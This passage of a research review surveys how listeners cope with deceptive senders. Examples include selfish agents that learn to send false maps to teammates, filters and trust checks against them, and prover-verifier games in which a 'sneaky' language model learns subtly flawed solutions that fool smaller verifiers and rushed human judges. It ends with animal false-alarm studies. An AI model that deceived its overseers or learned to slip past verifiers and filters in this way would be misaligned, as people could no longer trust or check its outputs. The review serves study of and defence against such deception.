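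To test directly whether an agent was listening, Lowe and colleagues changed only the message it received, tried each possible message in turn, and recorded how the probabilities of its acts changed. They call this measure the causal influence of communication. In 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, influence was within 2% of the value that meant no effect.

The agents had little reason to listen, because they could predict each other's moves about as well from the payoff table alone as from the table and message together. A listener may therefore ignore a channel because it is redundant rather than unreliable, as with the robots that had a compass.

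Switching off a communication channel after training is a poor test of whether the listener used it, because networks can fail when an input changes in an unfamiliar way, even if that input carried no information. Montes-Gonzalez had the same concern about nearly constant signals. Lowe and colleagues recommend training another pair of networks without the channel from the start and comparing the two pairs' rewards.

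### Testing for inversion

Even a good test of positive listening can't detect inversion, because it doesn't measure the direction of the response. Suppose one listener goes left 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B, while another does the reverse. Their values of r are 0.8 and −0.8, but a measure based on mutual information gives both the same score, so a test for inversion has to measure the sign of r.

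The sign can't be interpreted without a reference, since A may have meant "left" in one training run and "right" in another. One solution is to save a copy of the sender while it is honest and the listener is following it. After the live sender has changed and the listener has adapted, the experimenter turns off learning and plays the saved copy's messages to the listener. If the listener still finds the food 90% of the time, it is following the old meaning. If it succeeds half the time, it has probably stopped responding, and if it succeeds only 10% of the time, it has inverted the signal.

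An average over all situations can hide how a listener uses messages. A listener that follows messages in half of its situations and inverts them in the other half would score 50%, the same as one that ignores them. Lowe and colleagues identify a similar flaw in a measure called instantaneous coordination. It can be zero for a listener that responds perfectly if the right response changes with the payoffs. The test should therefore estimate r separately for each kind of situation.

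With more than two options, a listener that inverts messages would avoid the option each message indicates, for example by choosing place 3 less often after the message for place 3 than after other messages. The experimenter also needs to know how reliable the live sender currently is, to tell whether inverting its messages would help the listener or was only an accident of training. Cao and colleagues tested what the messages contained, and Lowe and colleagues tested whether listeners responded to messages, so neither set of results can show whether a listener inverted anything.

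### Senders learn to say what listeners already answer

So far both networks have started without a code. Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, asked what happens if something else in the environment already gives off useful signals. The listener can't tell whether a signal comes from that source or from the sender. If a share w of the signals comes from the outside source, the listener's belief about the state z after message m is

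P(z | m) = w × P(z | m, outside source) + (1 − w) × P(z)

An untrained sender contributes only the second term, which is the listener's starting belief. Suppose the food is equally likely to be on either side, the outside source is always right and w is 0.2. After the signal for "left", the chance that the food is there is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The listener has reason to go left, even though the sender is still producing noise. Once the listener does so, the sender has reason to copy the signal when the food is on the left. The formula is the same kind of mixture as Noor and Yang's model of partial trust, but here the trusted part gives an unreliable sender a way to start communicating.

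Cope and McBurney show how much this can help when signalling takes time that the sender could use for something else. Suppose the sender earns the team u by working instead of signalling, and the listener earns 1 by correctly guessing which of n equally likely states has occurred. A pair that never signals earns u + 1/n on average, so signalling is better only if the listener's guesses after a signal are right with probability greater than u + 1/n. With u at 0.5 and four states, they must be right over 75% of the time. Guessing slightly better than the 25% expected by chance doesn't make up for the lost work, so communication can't develop gradually from there.

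If the listener already responds to each signal with a different act, one suitable mutation in the sender may be enough to clear the gap. If the listener responds at random, both sides need suitable mutations at once. According to Cope and McBurney's formulas, clearing the gap is 400 times less likely in the second case if the listener has four acts and the chance of a large enough mutation is 1%.

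Cope and McBurney's experiments give more modest support. Two agents on a grid earned a reward only when both stood on the same resource, and the resources gave off signals that the agents could sometimes copy. In an evolutionary version, only three of ten runs succeeded whether or not the agents could copy, although the researchers report a benefit from copying among the successful runs.

In a version with reinforcement learning and five resource signals, agents earned 9.8 on average when they could copy none of the signals, 11.9 when they could copy one, and 8.5 when they could copy all five. With ten runs per group and a standard deviation of 7.9 among agents that couldn't copy, these averages don't establish that copying improves final performance. Copying had a clearer effect on consistency, reducing the standard deviation to 1.3 with one signal and 0.9 with all five.

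Copying rose sharply as the agents began to succeed, then declined once their performance levelled off. A copied signal helped at first, but a listener that couldn't tell a partner from a resource had trouble coordinating more precisely.

These agents shared all their rewards, but a sender with opposed interests can exploit the same opportunity. Cope and McBurney mention spiders that lure male moths by imitating the scent of females, and harmless moths that deter bats by imitating the sounds of toxic ones. Listeners may still do better to respond if enough of the signals are genuine, as with the green frogs' croaks.

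### Does learning settle down or keep chasing?

Two newer studies return to Crawford and Sobel's game with simpler learners. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) gave the sender and listener each a table of estimated payoffs to update from experience over up to ten million rounds. Both players converged on equilibrium play. Messages became less informative as the sender's bias grew, and at intermediate levels of bias they carried as much information as in the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative one. This supports Noukhovitch and colleagues' finding in a game with a theoretical benchmark.

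Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) reach a different result in *The Algorithmic Advantage*. Their sender also learns from a table of payoffs, but their listener always knows the sender's current strategy and gives the best response to it. They prove that when the bias is large enough to matter and the sender keeps experimenting a little, learning cannot settle at any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria.

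In simulations with 21 possible states, senders keep changing which messages they use. In the job example, the strongest applicants all send the same message, while the others report their ability almost exactly. Each of these others then learns to use the message of someone slightly stronger, and the employer lowers her reading of that message to match. The weakest applicant's old message is then sent only in random experiments, so the employer learns nothing from it and responds with an average job. That offer attracts applicants of middling ability, and the shift toward stronger applicants' messages continues.

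The applicants keep exaggerating and the employer keeps discounting what they say, but the messages remain highly informative. Both sides do better on average than in the best equilibrium. A listener can therefore benefit even if this cycle never ends, as long as it keeps adjusting to the exaggeration.

Two differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Condorelli and Furlan let experimentation die out, which eventually freezes both strategies, while Calvano and colleagues keep some experimentation going. Condorelli and Furlan's listener must also learn by trial and error. Neither study uses neural networks, so it is unclear which pattern would appear in larger systems. The older work on deception is also a limited guide because, as *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) notes, it mostly used settings where agents had little power to influence each other.

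A fast listener also allows communication to start. When interests were identical, Calvano and colleagues' sender learned to communicate even from pure babbling, and every run achieved at least 98% of the possible benefit. As soon as chance made a message slightly informative, the listener responded to it and the sender earned more for using it.

Even so, no run reached perfect communication. Because any message might be one of the sender's experiments, the listener gave each one less weight and chose more cautious acts. The sender could then gain by exaggerating to make up for this caution. Discounting can thus teach a sender to exaggerate even when its interests are identical to the listener's.

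Calvano and colleagues expect worse results if the listener adapts more slowly than the sender. The sender would then overcorrect for the listener's outdated responses, and its messages could become more and more extreme or collapse into babbling.

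## Training listeners against a sender that lies

A sender can change its signals faster than a slow listener can adapt to them. The extreme case is a frozen listener, which doesn't adapt at all, and many trained systems are frozen once their developers stop training them. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a selfish agent to send messages to a frozen team, then let the team resume training.

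### A team that shares what it sees

The agents move around a grid and see only their own surroundings. Each agent's network turns what the agent sees into a list of numbers and sends the list to every agent within range. The numbers have no preset meaning. The receiving agents add up their neighbours' lists, pass information on to agents further away, and use the result to choose a move.

Blumenkamp and Prorok used three tasks. In coverage, six agents explore a 24-by-24 grid in which 40% of the cells are obstacles, and an agent earns a point for each cell it is the first to enter. In split coverage, the agents start in the left half but earn points only in the right half, which they reach through a one-cell gap. In path planning, 16 agents in a small warehouse each have their own goal and earn a point for every step they spend there. Agents can't see each other or share a cell, so they need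 messages to stay out of each other's way.

Blumenkamp and Prorok first train all the agents to maximise their combined score. They then replace one with an agent that learns to maximise only its own score, while the others stay frozen. Finally, they train the team again with the selfish agent present.

The selfish agent learns by a variant of the REINFORCE rule:

change in its connections ∝ (its reward − its expected reward) × ∇(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

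Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the agents gave to the moves they made, and the sum includes the frozen teammates. Their networks can't change, but their moves depend on the selfish agent's messages. Training therefore adjusts those messages so that the teammates repeat moves that left the selfish agent with more points. This calculation requires access to the teammates' networks, which an outside attacker would rarely have.

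### What the lies cost

The table gives average scores over 100 test episodes. The team's figures are per agent.

| Task | Who | Team alone | Frozen team, liar's messages on | Frozen team, liar's messages off | Retrained team, liar's messages on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Team | 67.1 | 45.6 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| | Selfish agent | – | 103.7 | 45.5 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | Team | 52.9 | 34.8 | 47.5 | 50.8 |
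| | Selfish agent | – | 90.9 | 27.6 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Team | 29.1 | 8.9 | 28.0 | 27.1 |
| | Selfish agent | – | 37.7 | 17.8 | 5.6 |

The selfish agent more than doubled its score by communicating with frozen listeners. In path planning, its messages raised its own score by 20 points and lowered those of its 15 teammates by about 19 points each, or nearly 290 in total. The teammates ended up with 8.9, well below the 22.4 that the team scored without communication.

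The coverage scores are easier to understand as shares of a fixed pool of about 346 free cells. The notes to the researchers' code, *Adversarial Comms* (Blumenkamp and Prorok), describe a test that disables the selfish agent when the team plays alone, so the figure of 67.1 comes from five agents that together visited about 336 cells. In the other three columns, all six agents visited a total of between 332 and 339. In split coverage, the total was 264 or 265 every time. The lies changed which agents visited the cells but hardly affected the group's total by the end. After retraining, the coverage team was still about 32 cells short of its original total, nearly the same as the 33 cells the selfish agent took.

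To find out what the messages meant, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct an agent's map from its message, using examples from cooperative agents only. The cooperative agents' messages decoded into roughly what they had seen, but the selfish agent's decoded into false maps of the cells it had visited or, in path planning, a false goal.

A bad match alone would be weak evidence of lying, because gibberish also decodes into some map. But the researchers also decoded the teammates' internal estimates of what the whole group had covered, and found the false information there. Together with the selfish agent's higher scores, this is strong evidence that the messages misled the team in a way that benefited the selfish agent.

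The selfish agent's reward left out the others' points, but it had no instruction to harm them. It gained from misleading them because they wanted the same cells. As a control, Blumenkamp and Prorok confined it to the left half of a divided grid and the team to the right half, but still let messages cross. Switching its messages on or off then made no difference to the scores.

### What did retraining teach the team?

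After the team was retrained, the selfish agent scored lower in all three tasks than it had with its messages switched off. The gaps are too large to be chance variation between episodes, although another training run might produce different gaps. If the team had only learned to ignore the liar, the liar's score should have returned to roughly the messages-off level. In the coverage task, it fell to 32.9, compared with 45.5 with messages off.

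Blumenkamp and Prorok's results fit a retrained team that ignores the liar's messages better than one that inverts them. If teammates treated the liar's false map as evidence of the opposite, the team should do better with the liar's messages on than off. Blumenkamp and Prorok tested the team both ways and found that the messages no longer caused a loss, but they do not report that the messages helped. Ignoring the messages does not explain the liar's unusually low score, however.

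Faster movement may be part of the explanation. Only the first visitor to a cell earns the point, so a faster team leaves fewer points for the liar, regardless of how the team uses the messages. According to the code notes, the coverage team trains for another 20 million steps in this phase, as many as in the first.

The team may also have changed its own code. Each agent adds up its neighbours' messages before processing them, so it can't simply give one sender less weight. Suppose each message is two numbers and the team has been using the first. If the selfish agent corrupts the first number, the team can move its information to the second and ignore the first. The selfish agent learned to read the old code, so it would now get less information from the team's messages and might make worse moves.

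In *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, Piazza and Behzadan (2023) found some evidence for such a change when they repeated the coverage experiment with a smaller team. A filter they had trained to recognise the team's original messages stopped working after retraining, and they think the new messages no longer resembled the old ones.

Blumenkamp and Prorok's results don't distinguish between these explanations, but cutting the link between the liar and the retrained team in one direction at a time could. If the liar did better without the team's messages, the new code must have been misleading it. If the team did worse without the liar's messages, it must have been extracting something useful from them, perhaps by inverting them.

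The liar also seems to have had no chance to respond. Blumenkamp and Prorok write only that the team readapted to it, but Piazza and Behzadan, who used the same code, state both in their paper and in the notes to their own code, *ToM Against AdvComm*, that the selfish agent's policy stayed fixed in this phase. The experiment therefore covers one round, in which a sender adapts to frozen listeners and the listeners then adapt to a frozen sender. Blumenkamp and Prorok conclude that adaptation neutralises adversarial communication, but they have shown this only for a liar that can't adapt again. They leave training both sides together to future work.

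### Checking a report against the sender's behaviour

Retraining takes millions of steps, and a deployed team may not have time for it. Piazza and Behzadan proposed a defence that needs no further training. Each agent sends its raw observation instead of a coded version. The listener feeds that observation into its own policy to find the move it would make in the sender's place, then watches what the sender does. It calculates

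shortfall = value of the expected move − value of the observed move

If the shortfall exceeds a threshold, the listener counts the move as inconsistent with the report. For example, an agent might report unvisited cells on its right and none on its left, then turn left. A cooperative agent would have turned right, so the listener becomes less likely to accept its next message. Trust starts at 100% and moves up or down with the agent's record of consistent and inconsistent moves. The listener never needs to find out directly whether a report was true.

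Checking a sender's reports against its moves only works if the listener can see those moves, knows how a cooperative agent would behave and can rely on the sender's reported location. Piazza and Behzadan assume that all cooperative agents share one policy and that a third party verifies locations. A liar could evade the check by acting as if its false report were true, but it might then have to give up the cells it was lying to obtain.

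In tests with three cooperative agents and one selfish one, the defence performed about as well as the message filter before retraining, and only the defence still worked afterwards. It wrongly classed cooperative agents as unreliable more often than it wrongly classed the selfish one as reliable. When Piazza and Behzadan made the selfish agent send correct messages, the cooperative agents did about as well as when it sent nothing, so most of the harm came from the lies rather than from having a competitor on the grid.

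*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) applies a related idea to networks of traffic signals. To identify compromised agents, its detector combines patterns in each agent's behaviour with statistics on how much the learned communication system relies on that agent. In a network of 100 agents, with 10% controlled by attackers, the detector had a 98% chance of ranking a randomly chosen compromised agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. The figure was 84% in a network of 25 agents where attackers flipped observations. These figures measure only detection, and Murimi warns against treating them as evidence that the network would keep working well under attack.

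### Weighing and repairing messages

A listener that can't watch the senders' moves can still compare their messages with each other. Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) did this in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, using the fact that nearby agents see overlapping parts of the world. Their model learns how closely messages should agree, given the distance between the senders. A listener then estimates the probability that each neighbour is truthful and multiplies the neighbour's message by that probability. Because a probability can't be negative, the filter can discount or ignore a message but can't invert it.

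How well the filter worked depended on what the liar knew. Mitchell and colleagues first tested it on a classification task in which six agents pooled their observations. The table gives the cooperative agents' accuracy.

| Other agent | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| Faulty, with no aim | 74.2% | 74.6% |
| Liar that doesn't expect a filter | 50.2% | 75.2% |
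| Liar that keeps its messages within the normal range | 54.9% | 73.5% |
| Liar trained against this filter | – | 63.5% |

A sender that made random errors did little harm even without a filter, so robustness to random errors is weak evidence of robustness to lies. The filter also had to allow for a realistic number of liars. In a group of eight with two liars, accuracy was 74.8% when the filter allowed for two, but only 57.8% when it allowed for one.

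Mitchell and colleagues then returned to the coverage task. Without the filter, a selfish agent that hadn't been trained against it covered 4.3 times as much area as the average teammate. With the filter, that agent covered only 0.8 times as much. A selfish agent trained against the filter still covered 2.4 times as much. Mitchell and colleagues argue that no filter can reliably catch every liar while leaving honest teams almost unaffected, because a capable liar can make its messages as similar to honest ones as it needs to. A filter can still limit the harm by forcing the liar to stay close to what an honest agent might send.

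Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, tried to repair suspicious messages as well as detect them. One network estimates the probability that a message is malicious, and a second replaces suspicious messages with estimates of the originals. The second network learns from pairs of original and attacked messages, so the trainers must know which messages the attacker changed and their original contents.

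Repair goes further than discounting because the listener uses the misleading signal to recover the truth, as in inversion. It can succeed only if the altered message still contains traces of the original. Xue and colleagues' attacker adds its changes to the honest message and is penalized for changing it too much, which should help preserve those traces. Xue and colleagues also assume that multiple malicious agents would not coordinate with each other and would otherwise behave normally.

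In one task, three predators had to cooperate to catch prey on a grid. A malicious predator reduced the team's score by 40% in the easier version and 33% in the harder one, and the trained filter brought the score back close to normal. In a traffic task, the attack reduced the success rate on an easy map from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%.

Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and retrained the attacker. The predators' scores fell again, by about 30% and 20%. The filter had learned to recognise one attacker's behaviour and, once frozen, could not adapt when that behaviour changed.

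### Training attackers and defenders in turn

Xue and colleagues respond by training both sides in rounds and keeping every version. In each round, they train a new attacker against the current mixture of defenders and a new defender against the current mixture of attackers. They then play every attacker against every defender, enter the average scores in a table, and calculate the equilibrium of the resulting game. The equilibrium gives the frequency of each version in the next round's mixtures.

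The food game with a rival sender shows the reason for keeping old versions of the attacker and defender. If each new version replaced the last, the two could repeat the four-stage chase forever. A table of all the versions instead yields an even mixture of following and inverting the signal, which no attacker can exploit. This mixture is also the babbling equilibrium, so the defender protects itself by giving up the information in the signal. A team would lose more useful information this way, because most of its messages come from agents with shared interests.

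The repeatedly trained defenders did slightly better than a single filter in all six of Xue and colleagues' main comparisons. The average score rose from 40.7 to 41.8 in the easier predator task and from 31.9 to 35.4 in the harder one. The gains were 8% and 9% in two battle scenarios from the computer game StarCraft II. A harder test would be to freeze the finished mixture and train a new attacker against it, as Xue and colleagues had done with the single filter.

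Alternating training can also fail. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, trained an agent and an attacker in turn, without storing a population of earlier versions. The agent was no more robust than one with no defence. The attacker could replace two of the agent's eight or nine incoming messages with any content, and they think this gave it too many options for the agent to learn to resist. The studies differ in both the attacks and the training methods, so they don't establish that storing old versions caused the difference in results.

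### Outvoting a minority of liars

Sun and colleagues preferred a defence that does not require predicting the attacker. They train an agent to act on a small random selection of its messages. In use, the agent works out what it would do given each possible selection of that size, then takes the most common action. For continuous choices, such as speed, it takes the median.

Suppose an agent receives eight messages, two of them false, and uses each pair of messages to recommend an action. Of the 28 pairs, 15 contain only honest messages and 13 contain at least one lie. The median recommendation must lie within the range of actions that the honest pairs recommend, whatever the lies are. If the pairs vote between separate options instead, a winning action with more than 13 votes must have the support of at least one honest pair.

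The guarantee for the median disappears when most groups include a liar. With three liars, only 10 of the 28 pairs are honest. With two liars and groups of three messages, only 20 of the 56 groups are honest. Smaller groups give more protection but let the agent combine less information at a time. If the agent considers messages one at a time, the median can withstand any minority of liars.

In a foraging task with nine agents and an inventory task with ten, one or two liars hardly affected agents that used this method. Agents without it lost much of their reward and sometimes did worse than agents that never communicated. With three liars, the method still outperformed the alternatives. Some of the attacks on the inventory agents flipped the reported demand. A listener that recognised the flip could have reversed it to recover the true demand, whereas voting can only stop false reports from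 deciding the outcome.

Voting relies on honest senders having overlapping information. If only one agent has seen the food, the vote may discard the most valuable message in the group. Mitchell and colleagues found a similar drawback in the coverage task, where replacing the sum of neighbours' messages with a median cut an honest team's performance to 71% of its usual level.

*Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a way to train a team to depend less on any one channel. An adversary learns which channels matter most and blocks them while the communication policy retrains, so the team has to spread its communication more widely. This prepares listeners to lose an important sender, but it doesn't directly teach them to handle one that lies, because a blocked channel carries no false information.

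### An arms race in natural language

The defences so far mostly deal with lists of numbers or simple observations. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained language models to write and judge solutions to school mathematics problems. The listener, or verifier, is a smaller model that scores each solution. The sender, or prover, earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier when it plays a helpful role, and for convincing solutions with wrong answers when it plays a sneaky one.

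In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The researchers then freeze it and train the prover in both roles. For the next round, they replace part of the verifier's training data with an equal number of the new solutions. Both models return to their original state between rounds, so only the training data carries over. It still includes solutions from earlier rounds, which helps prevent old tricks from working again.

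The sneaky prover earns its reward only for wrong answers, so it can't switch back to honesty as a sender in the food game can, and the verifier always has something to detect.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that scored as well as correct ones. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers against the verifiers. When the verifier was pretrained with a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers a tenth of that size remained vulnerable for several rounds.

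The sneaky prover's lies also improved with training. Its early wrong solutions often contained several obvious mistakes or steps that didn't follow, while later ones were mostly sound with one subtle flaw. In a pilot study, people with limited time became worse at spotting these errors as training progressed, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that the study had design flaws. In a separate evaluation, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as training progressed. Training a listener this way can therefore produce a better liar as well as honest senders that are easier to check.

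Training against the prover didn't always make the verifier more robust. A verifier as large as the prover did not improve, perhaps because the sneaky prover could more easily predict its mistakes. A verifier with only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable. In another version, the researchers gave the prover a fixed penalty for any answer that didn't suit its role, and the lies did not become consistently harder to find. They suspect that the honest and sneaky roles developed different styles, which would have let the verifier tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics. Relying on style would not help it against a liar who copied the honest style.

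The method depends on knowing the correct answers during training, which protects a listener from learning to distrust a good source. School mathematics meets this condition unusually well. The method also has a drawback for honest senders, because the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put Kirchner and colleagues' figures at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model.

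Kim and Lee avoid this loss by splitting the sender into two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer. A sneaky version of the rewriting model learns to argue for wrong answers. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the rewritten solutions were right on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single prover trained in the older way. The sneaky model again needed more training in the second round than in the first. Kim and Lee ran no tests with human judges, and they note that their single prover may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

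Another successor, *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), uses random noise instead of a trained liar. One model searches for evidence and another uses it to produce an answer, with noise in the evidence standing in for a sneaky searcher. This is simpler than training an adversary, but the noise isn't targeted at the listener's weaknesses. Mitchell and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters, since their faulty sender was almost harmless and their best-informed liar was not. The 2026 paper suggests training an adversarial searcher where suitable noise is hard to produce.

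In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained listeners for a conversation in which one speaker has reason to lie. Their agents play a version of the game Among Us, where crew members try to identify an impostor who is killing them. After every message, each crew member predicts who the impostor is, and training rewards correct predictions. Crew members also earn rewards for messages that raise the others' suspicion of the real impostor.

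The trained crews won about twice as often as crews that learned only from winning or losing, and they learned to accuse suspects and offer evidence. Sarkar and colleagues also tested them against impostors that adapted, and report that the crews' communication still worked. A crew member in this game can compare an accusation with what it saw in the rooms and what the other players report, so it doesn't have to choose between trusting a speaker and doing the opposite.

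## Animals and people who find a sender unreliable

An animal that hears an alarm call can check it by looking for the danger. If no predator appears, the listener has a reason to doubt the next call. Biologists study this doubt by playing recorded calls through loudspeakers, which lets them control how often each caller is right. Economists and psychologists run similar experiments on people, with small sums of money at stake.

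### Callers who raise false alarms

Richardson's ground squirrels call out when they see a badger or a coyote. In 2001, James Hare and Brent Atkins tested whether the squirrels discount callers who have been wrong. *When ground squirrels cry badger* (Milius) describes how they played one squirrel's calls while wheeling a stuffed badger towards the colony, and another squirrel's calls with no badger. By the tenth false alarm, the listeners had stopped taking up the watchful postures they use for real threats. They still responded strongly to the caller they had heard with the badger, even when the badger was absent.

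Silvestri, Morgan and Ridley (2019), in *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness to alarm calls*, used a similar design with Western Australian magpies. In each of eight social groups, they recorded alarm calls from two adults of the same sex and rank, and chose a third adult as the listener. They played each caller's alarm eight times, 30 seconds apart. For one caller, they pulled a rubber snake on a fishing line at every call, and for the other they kept the snake hidden. The table gives the share of time that listeners spent on watch in the 30 seconds after a call.

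| | After the first call | After the eighth call |
|---|---|---|
| Snake visible | 71.6% | 56.1% |
| No snake | 59.4% | 9.1% |

Repetition alone can't explain the fall to 9.1%, because the listeners heard both callers equally often. Ten minutes later, the researchers played one more call from each caller without the snake. The magpies were more watchful after the call they had previously heard with the snake, but did not completely ignore the other one.

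Before any calls, the magpies spent about 11.5% of their time on watch. By the eighth false alarm they spent 9.1%, so they were no more watchful than usual and were in effect ignoring the call. A magpie that inverted the alarm would relax on hearing it and become less watchful than usual. With only eight birds, the difference between 11.5% and 9.1% is far too small to suggest this.

The study used only one recording of each caller's alarm, so the magpies may have learned to doubt that recording rather than the bird that made it. Silvestri and colleagues say further work is needed to establish whether magpies tell individual callers apart.

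Watchfulness can also be a misleading measure of belief. A listener may watch more because it believes the alarm, or because it doubts the caller and has to check for itself. The second reason may explain the behavior of yellow-bellied marmots, which Rauber and Manser (2018) mention in *Experience of the signaller explains the use of social versus personal information*. The marmots' vigilance fell most after calls from reliable callers.

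### How far the doubt spreads

Wild vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for different predators. In 1988, Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth tested whether a monkey who had learned to ignore another's leopard alarm would also ignore that caller's eagle alarm. When a monkey repeatedly heard a recording of the leopard alarm with no leopard nearby, she soon stopped responding to it, but she still responded strongly to the same caller's eagle alarm. Cheney and Seyfarth summarise the results in *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (1996).

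Vervets did extend their doubt from one call to another with a similar meaning. Female vervets often give a long trill, the "wrr", when they see a neighbouring group, and a different-sounding "chutter" if the encounter becomes aggressive. A listener that had stopped responding to one female's wrr also responded weakly to that female's chutter. In the 1988 experiments, however, the listener still responded to a different female's chutter. The doubt was therefore specific to both the caller and the subject of her call.

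Cheney and Seyfarth conclude that vervets compare calls by meaning and not just by sound. The meanings may be less specific than this suggests, though, because male vervets use the same alarm calls for ground predators and neighbouring groups.

A strong response to the eagle alarm also doesn't show that the listener had no doubts about it. Suppose a listener has heard so many false leopard alarms that only two equally likely explanations remain. Either the caller is wrong about everything, or she is wrong only about leopards and 80% of her eagle alarms are true. Her next eagle alarm then has a 40% chance of being true, which is half its former reliability but, by the action rule, still ample reason to take cover. Playbacks detect doubt only when it has spread far enough to change behaviour, and the more harmful a missed alarm would be, the more doubt can spread undetected.

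Tufted capuchin monkeys discount alarms when they are competing for food. Low-ranking capuchins sometimes give a false alarm when a dominant monkey controls a good source of food, and take the food if the others run. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* (Wheeler and Hammerschmidt, 2012) reports that listeners competing for food run away less often after an alarm than they otherwise would, but look around about as often. This makes sense because looking around takes little effort and doesn't mean giving up the food, so it is worth doing even when a predator is much less likely.

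Wheeler and Hammerschmidt tested whether capuchins' false alarms sounded different from real ones. They recorded false alarms at platforms baited with bananas and played them back when the monkeys weren't competing for food. The monkeys reacted to them as often as to alarms provoked by model predators, so the setting seems to explain their scepticism better than the sound does. The researchers leave open whether capuchins interpret the alarm differently when they are competing for food or simply pay less attention to all signals.

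Siberian jays seem to judge a caller by its relationship to them. Neighbouring jays sometimes give a false hawk alarm to get at food in another group's territory. In *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) played hawk alarms to breeding jays that were feeding alone. One experiment compared strangers with birds that had belonged to the listener's group two to five years earlier, and the other compared strangers with current neighbours.

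| Caller | Average time until the listener left | Average time until it returned |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 45.1 seconds | 68.0 seconds |
| Former group member | 0.3 seconds | 437.2 seconds |
| Stranger, first experiment | 9.2 seconds | 183.6 seconds |
| Neighbour | 20.1 seconds | 193.0 seconds |
| Stranger, second experiment | 15.2 seconds | 131.7 seconds |

In Cunha and Griesser's study, jays left significantly sooner after a neighbour's or a stranger's alarm than when they heard no alarm. Discounting therefore describes their response better than the researchers' conclusion that jays trust only the alarms of birds they have cooperated with. The comparison with no alarm is a little loose, because the researchers measured undisturbed feeding in a different year.

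The jays treated neighbours no worse than strangers, although only the neighbours had had a chance to deceive them. How long two birds had been neighbours made no difference either. The beta formula would instead give every stranger the same starting estimate and lower it for each neighbour caught lying. A jay that distrusts every bird outside its group doesn't have to be fooled by each one first, but it also discounts the honest ones. It may not even need to remember individuals, since jays that have lived together sound more alike.

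The jays' scepticism makes sense because hawks rarely appear. The researchers observed a false alarm about every five days and a perched hawk about once every eight and a half months, or roughly 52 false alarms for each hawk. Even if a neighbour called at every hawk, only about 2% of neighbours' alarms would be true. Fleeing at once would be worthwhile only if ignoring a real alarm were more than about 50 times as bad as fleeing from a false one.

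In an earlier experiment, breeding jays that were feeding with juveniles all left immediately after a stranger's alarm call. Cunha and Griesser suggest that the juveniles need to learn what the call means. A simpler possibility is that parents have more to lose from ignoring a real alarm when their young are present.

Some listeners discount callers who may be inexperienced, even without any sign of deception. Meerkats take turns as sentinels, giving a calming call while the others forage. Rauber and Manser found that foragers were about half as vigilant when they heard the most frequent sentinels as when they heard rare ones. The researchers suspect that frequent sentinels are more reliable, but have not tested this.

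Sloan (2005), in *The perception of response urgency by juvenile and adult Richardson's ground squirrels*, found that adults ignored differences in the rate and length of juveniles' alarm calls, perhaps because juveniles know little about predators. Adults were also more watchful after calls from two squirrels than after two bouts of calling from one, so they seem to treat a second caller as better evidence than repetition. Juveniles responded about equally in both cases.

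### A thief that changes its alarm

Unlike the recordings used in playback experiments, fork-tailed drongos can change their signals when listeners stop believing them. *Masters of the art of deception*, in The Citizen, describes how these African birds follow other animals that are foraging, and how small ground-feeding birds and mammals rely on them as lookouts. A drongo sometimes gives a false alarm, then steals the food that the others abandon as they flee.

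In *Deception by flexible alarm mimicry in an African bird*, Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014) report on 688 attempts by drongos in the Kalahari Desert to take food. They found that drongos imitate the alarm calls of the species they steal from. Victims respond less when they hear the same false alarm repeatedly, but a different alarm restores the response. Drongos often change their alarm when they try to rob the same victim again.

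Switching alarms works because the victims come to doubt only the call they have just heard, not every call the drongo can make. A drongo has many alarms, so it can stop using one before its victims learn to ignore it. The vervets that dismissed a caller's leopard alarm but heeded her eagle alarm could have been deceived in the same way. The unrelated robots in Lausanne had only a blue light, so when it attracted competitors, all they could do was use it less near food.

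Imitation gives the drongo a further advantage because other animals use the same calls honestly. If one in ten of the starling alarms a victim hears comes from a drongo, and all of the drongo's alarms are false, the alarm becomes only a tenth less reliable. Cope and McBurney's model of copied signals has the same structure. The honest callers keep the alarm credible, so the drongo can exploit it unless the victim can tell who is calling.

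A victim might do best to flee even if it recognises the drongo. If ignoring a real predator is on average 1,000 times as harmful as dropping the food, fleeing is worthwhile as long as more than one alarm in 1,000 is true. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt make the same point about alarm calls in general.

It would make no sense for the victim to invert the drongo's alarm and treat it as a sign of safety. That would require a predator to be less likely after the alarm than after silence, and the drongo also warns of real predators. Its lies can at worst make the alarm nearly worthless, in which case the victim should ignore it.

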